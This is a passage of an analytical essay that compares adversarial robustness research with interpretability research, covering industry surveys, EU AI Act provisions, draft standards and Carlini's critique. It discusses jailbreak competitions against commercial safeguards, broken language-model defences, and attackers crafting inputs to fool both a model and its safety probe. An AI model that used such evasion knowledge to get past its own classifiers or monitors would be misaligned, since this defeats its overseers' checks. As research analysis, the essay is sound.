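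However, the robustness proofs don't cover the most important systems. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), more than 100 contributors from 13 countries judged that methods for proving how a system will behave, or for putting numerical limits on its behaviour, are not yet practical for the most advanced models. A bank choosing between two chatbots therefore won't have certificates to compare.

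### Use by firms and developers

In 2020, robustness research was already producing hundreds of papers a year, but few firms used it. Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) and found that most lacked the tools to prevent, detect or respond to attacks on their models. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and found that organisations had more defences if they had already faced threats or expected to become a target.

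In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals about their concern over attacks. Those with a security background were more concerned (p = 0.017 and 0.035 on two measures), while a machine-learning background made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.101 and 0.056). The researchers concluded that machine-learning engineers need more security education.

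That may be good advice, but the survey is weak evidence for it. The researchers ran six such tests, and a common correction for multiple tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/6, or about 0.008. Neither security result meets it. The values 0.035 and 0.056 are also too close to show a real difference between the two backgrounds.

A much larger survey suggests that firms have become more careful. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations now assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all organisations, 40% do so periodically, 24% do so only once, and about a third have no process for it.

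These figures are weak evidence about adversarial testing, because a company can assess a tool's security without attacking the model, for example by asking the supplier how it stores customer data. According to AB magazine, the sample was 804 executives, academics, and cybersecurity leaders from government and civil society in 92 countries. Their organisations probably give security more attention than most.

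Developers of advanced models routinely do adversarial testing. The Singapore report calls red-teaming a pillar of risk assessment, but it is more critical of the defences and describes adversarial training as "a standard but flawed defense". In one competition, people found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial systems. But the report also credits developers with greatly increasing the effort an attacker needs.

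Some of these developers also use interpretability to supplement their tests of a model's aims and to monitor models as they run. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's report, it is still unclear whether the newer techniques do better than simple ones. Robustness research is ahead by this criterion because developers treat attacks as a basic test and interpretability mostly as an addition.

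The two fields also overlap. Anthropic's latest Constitutional Classifiers include a linear probe, which is a standard interpretability tool, and Anthropic measured how well the system works by paying people to attack it.

### Robustness in law and standards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

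Lawyers and researchers use the word "robustness" differently. In the EU AI Act it mainly concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, which a provider might handle with a backup system, while deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. A model's robust accuracy is therefore evidence about what the Act calls cybersecurity, and a provider who reads only the paragraph on robustness would miss the part about adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) examines such gaps between the legal terms and the research, and finds shortcomings in the Act's provisions.

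Under Article 15 of the Act, the European Commission must encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness, but the Act sets no minimum score. The Commission has also asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write detailed standards on subjects including robustness, cybersecurity, transparency and human oversight. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that follow such standards can receive a presumption of compliance.

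The standard on attacks is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) has clauses on adversarial testing, what testers should assume the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. A threat model covers much the same questions. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, which would exclude a large printed patch, but its broader definition of model evasion includes one.

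The draft explicitly offers no guarantee against all attacks. It also lets a provider replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure, if the provider can justify it. This flexibility is sensible when so many defences have failed, but it leaves room for weak tests, so an auditor would still have to judge the quality of the attacks used. The consultation began in May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry gives January 2027 as the planned publication date.

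### Explanation in law and standards

The Act also covers interpretability, but less specifically. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret and use their output. The instructions must describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so a system need not have such features.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that seriously affects them. They can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, a bank that uses a credit score to refuse a loan might explain that the score decided the matter and that two missed payments lowered it most. The customer would not need to know what the network's neurons did, but the bank would need to know that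 the missed payments actually lowered the score most. Article 86 contains no test for whether such an explanation is correct.

International standards bodies have published documents on both subjects. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official list from Luxembourg, includes a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks and a 2025 specification on explainability and interpretability. The European standards on cybersecurity, transparency and human oversight were still in development in July 2026.

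Nobody has to comply with Articles 13 and 15 yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, until an amendment in July delayed them. The European Commission now lists the dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Legislators had required robustness before there was an agreed way for companies to demonstrate it, and according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies access to the standards before the rules apply.

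### The case from quick refutation

Some people consider robustness research more mature because others can refute its claims quickly. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2024 talk, Carlini said that two days are enough to tell whether a defence for image classifiers works. Testing is this fast because an attacker can use gradients to search for the model's mistakes. People looking for bugs in ordinary software can't do this, because a compiled program has no gradient to follow.

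Claims about interpretability usually take longer to test than claims about adversarial robustness. Two years passed between the paper on the Mary and John circuit and the study of the inputs on which it performs worst, and the second group had to design a new test first.

This argument fits the first four criteria well for small changes to images, but it is much weaker for language models. In the same talk, Carlini doubted that anyone could check a language-model defence in the same way. Nasr and colleagues have since broken twelve such defences, so they can be refuted. But people also found attacks that the programs had missed, so nobody could be confident that a defence worked just because all the programs had failed to break it.

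Refuting defences quickly doesn't by itself produce one that works. Carlini made this point in his 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, by comparing the field with cryptography. Cryptographers also attack each other's designs, and within six years they had AES, an encryption standard that Carlini calls "basically perfect". After more than six years, robustness researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

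Comparing adversarial robustness with cryptography is a little unfair. An image classifier has to match people's judgement of what a picture shows, which nobody can write down as a formula, whereas cipher designers can choose any function that is easy to compute with the key and hard to reverse without it.

### Carlini's warning

Carlini gave the 2024 talk to researchers who want AI systems to behave well even in the worst case, and offered adversarial machine learning as a cautionary tale. The argument goes roughly like this:

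1. Making an image classifier ignore tiny changes is a simple problem to state, and gradients make a defence easy to test.
2. Researchers wrote about nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on it.
3. Making a language model safe is a harder problem, both to define and to test.
4. Researchers should therefore avoid any problem that includes adversarial examples as a special case, because they will fail at that part.

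As evidence for the second step, Carlini showed how the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had changed over time. In 2020 it seemed on track to reach about 90% by 2024, but progress then slowed sharply.

"Very limited progress" is somewhat harsh for this benchmark. Between 2020 and 2024, the share of images that the best model gets wrong under attack fell by about 23%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people score about 90%, and the best model's score closed roughly 64% of the gap to that level between 2018 and 2024.

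Carlini's description is fair when applied to the field's larger aim. Even when the attacker may make only one kind of change to tiny pictures, the best model gets more than a quarter of them wrong. The record accuracy had not risen by July 2026, two years after the talk.

The fourth step is harder to follow than it sounds. Carlini points out that attacking a model is also a good way to estimate its worst-case behaviour. If an attacker can't make a model deceive its user, the model is unlikely to do so by chance. Anyone who wants that much assurance therefore has to deal with adversarial examples too.

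Researchers could make the problem easier by assuming a weaker attacker. Carlini accepts that the original problem may have been too hard, because the attacker has full access to the model and can change any pixel. The 2022 slides call for more attacks and defences on practical systems instead. Carlini also accepts that language models might be easier to defend than image classifiers, although this would be harder to confirm.

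Carlini's warning applies to only some interpretability research. Researchers can explain how a model answers an ordinary question without solving adversarial examples, but a developer who relies on a probe to catch misuse has to solve them, because an attacker can look for a request that fools both the model and the probe.

This is consistent with the view that the field's methods are mature. In the 2022 slides, Carlini credits the field with having "gotten really good at knowing how to evaluate correctly", but he denies that good evaluation has led to good defences.

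### Whether understanding needs a different standard

Others object to the comparison itself. They say a defence has to stop attacks, but interpretability researchers want to understand models, and understanding can be valuable even if it prevents nothing. Potts's comparison with biology supports this view, because biologists who work out how a cell copies its DNA have learned something important whether or not it leads to a treatment.

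Interpretability is basic research, which is a good reason not to expect proofs of safety from it or to judge it only by how many attacks it prevents. Low use in industry is also a weaker criticism of it, because basic research often takes a long time to find applications.

But the other criteria still apply. An explanation can be wrong, so researchers need to agree on what it should predict and reject it when the prediction fails. Biologists do this with controlled experiments. Interpretability researchers have similar tools, such as activation patching, but they do not yet agree on which results would count against an explanation.

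The objection is also unconvincing when someone uses interpretability to argue that a model is safe. That is a claim about what the model will do, and it should face the same tests as the same claim from a red team. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards this view in their new priorities.

### Mature methods and solved problems

The three views conflict less if we separate the maturity of a field's methods from its success. Robustness research on CIFAR-10 has mature methods but has not succeeded. The problem is precisely defined, the test is public, and a new attack can correct a wrong result within days. Researchers know the problem is unsolved because of these methods. If they had kept using the weak attacks of 2017, it might look solved.

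The Mary and John circuit, by contrast, was a partial success with immature methods. Researchers had no agreed way to measure whether the circuit was complete, and it left out a lot. Yet it correctly explained part of how GPT-2 chooses a name, and the researchers used that explanation to work out how an added sentence could make the model choose the wrong one.
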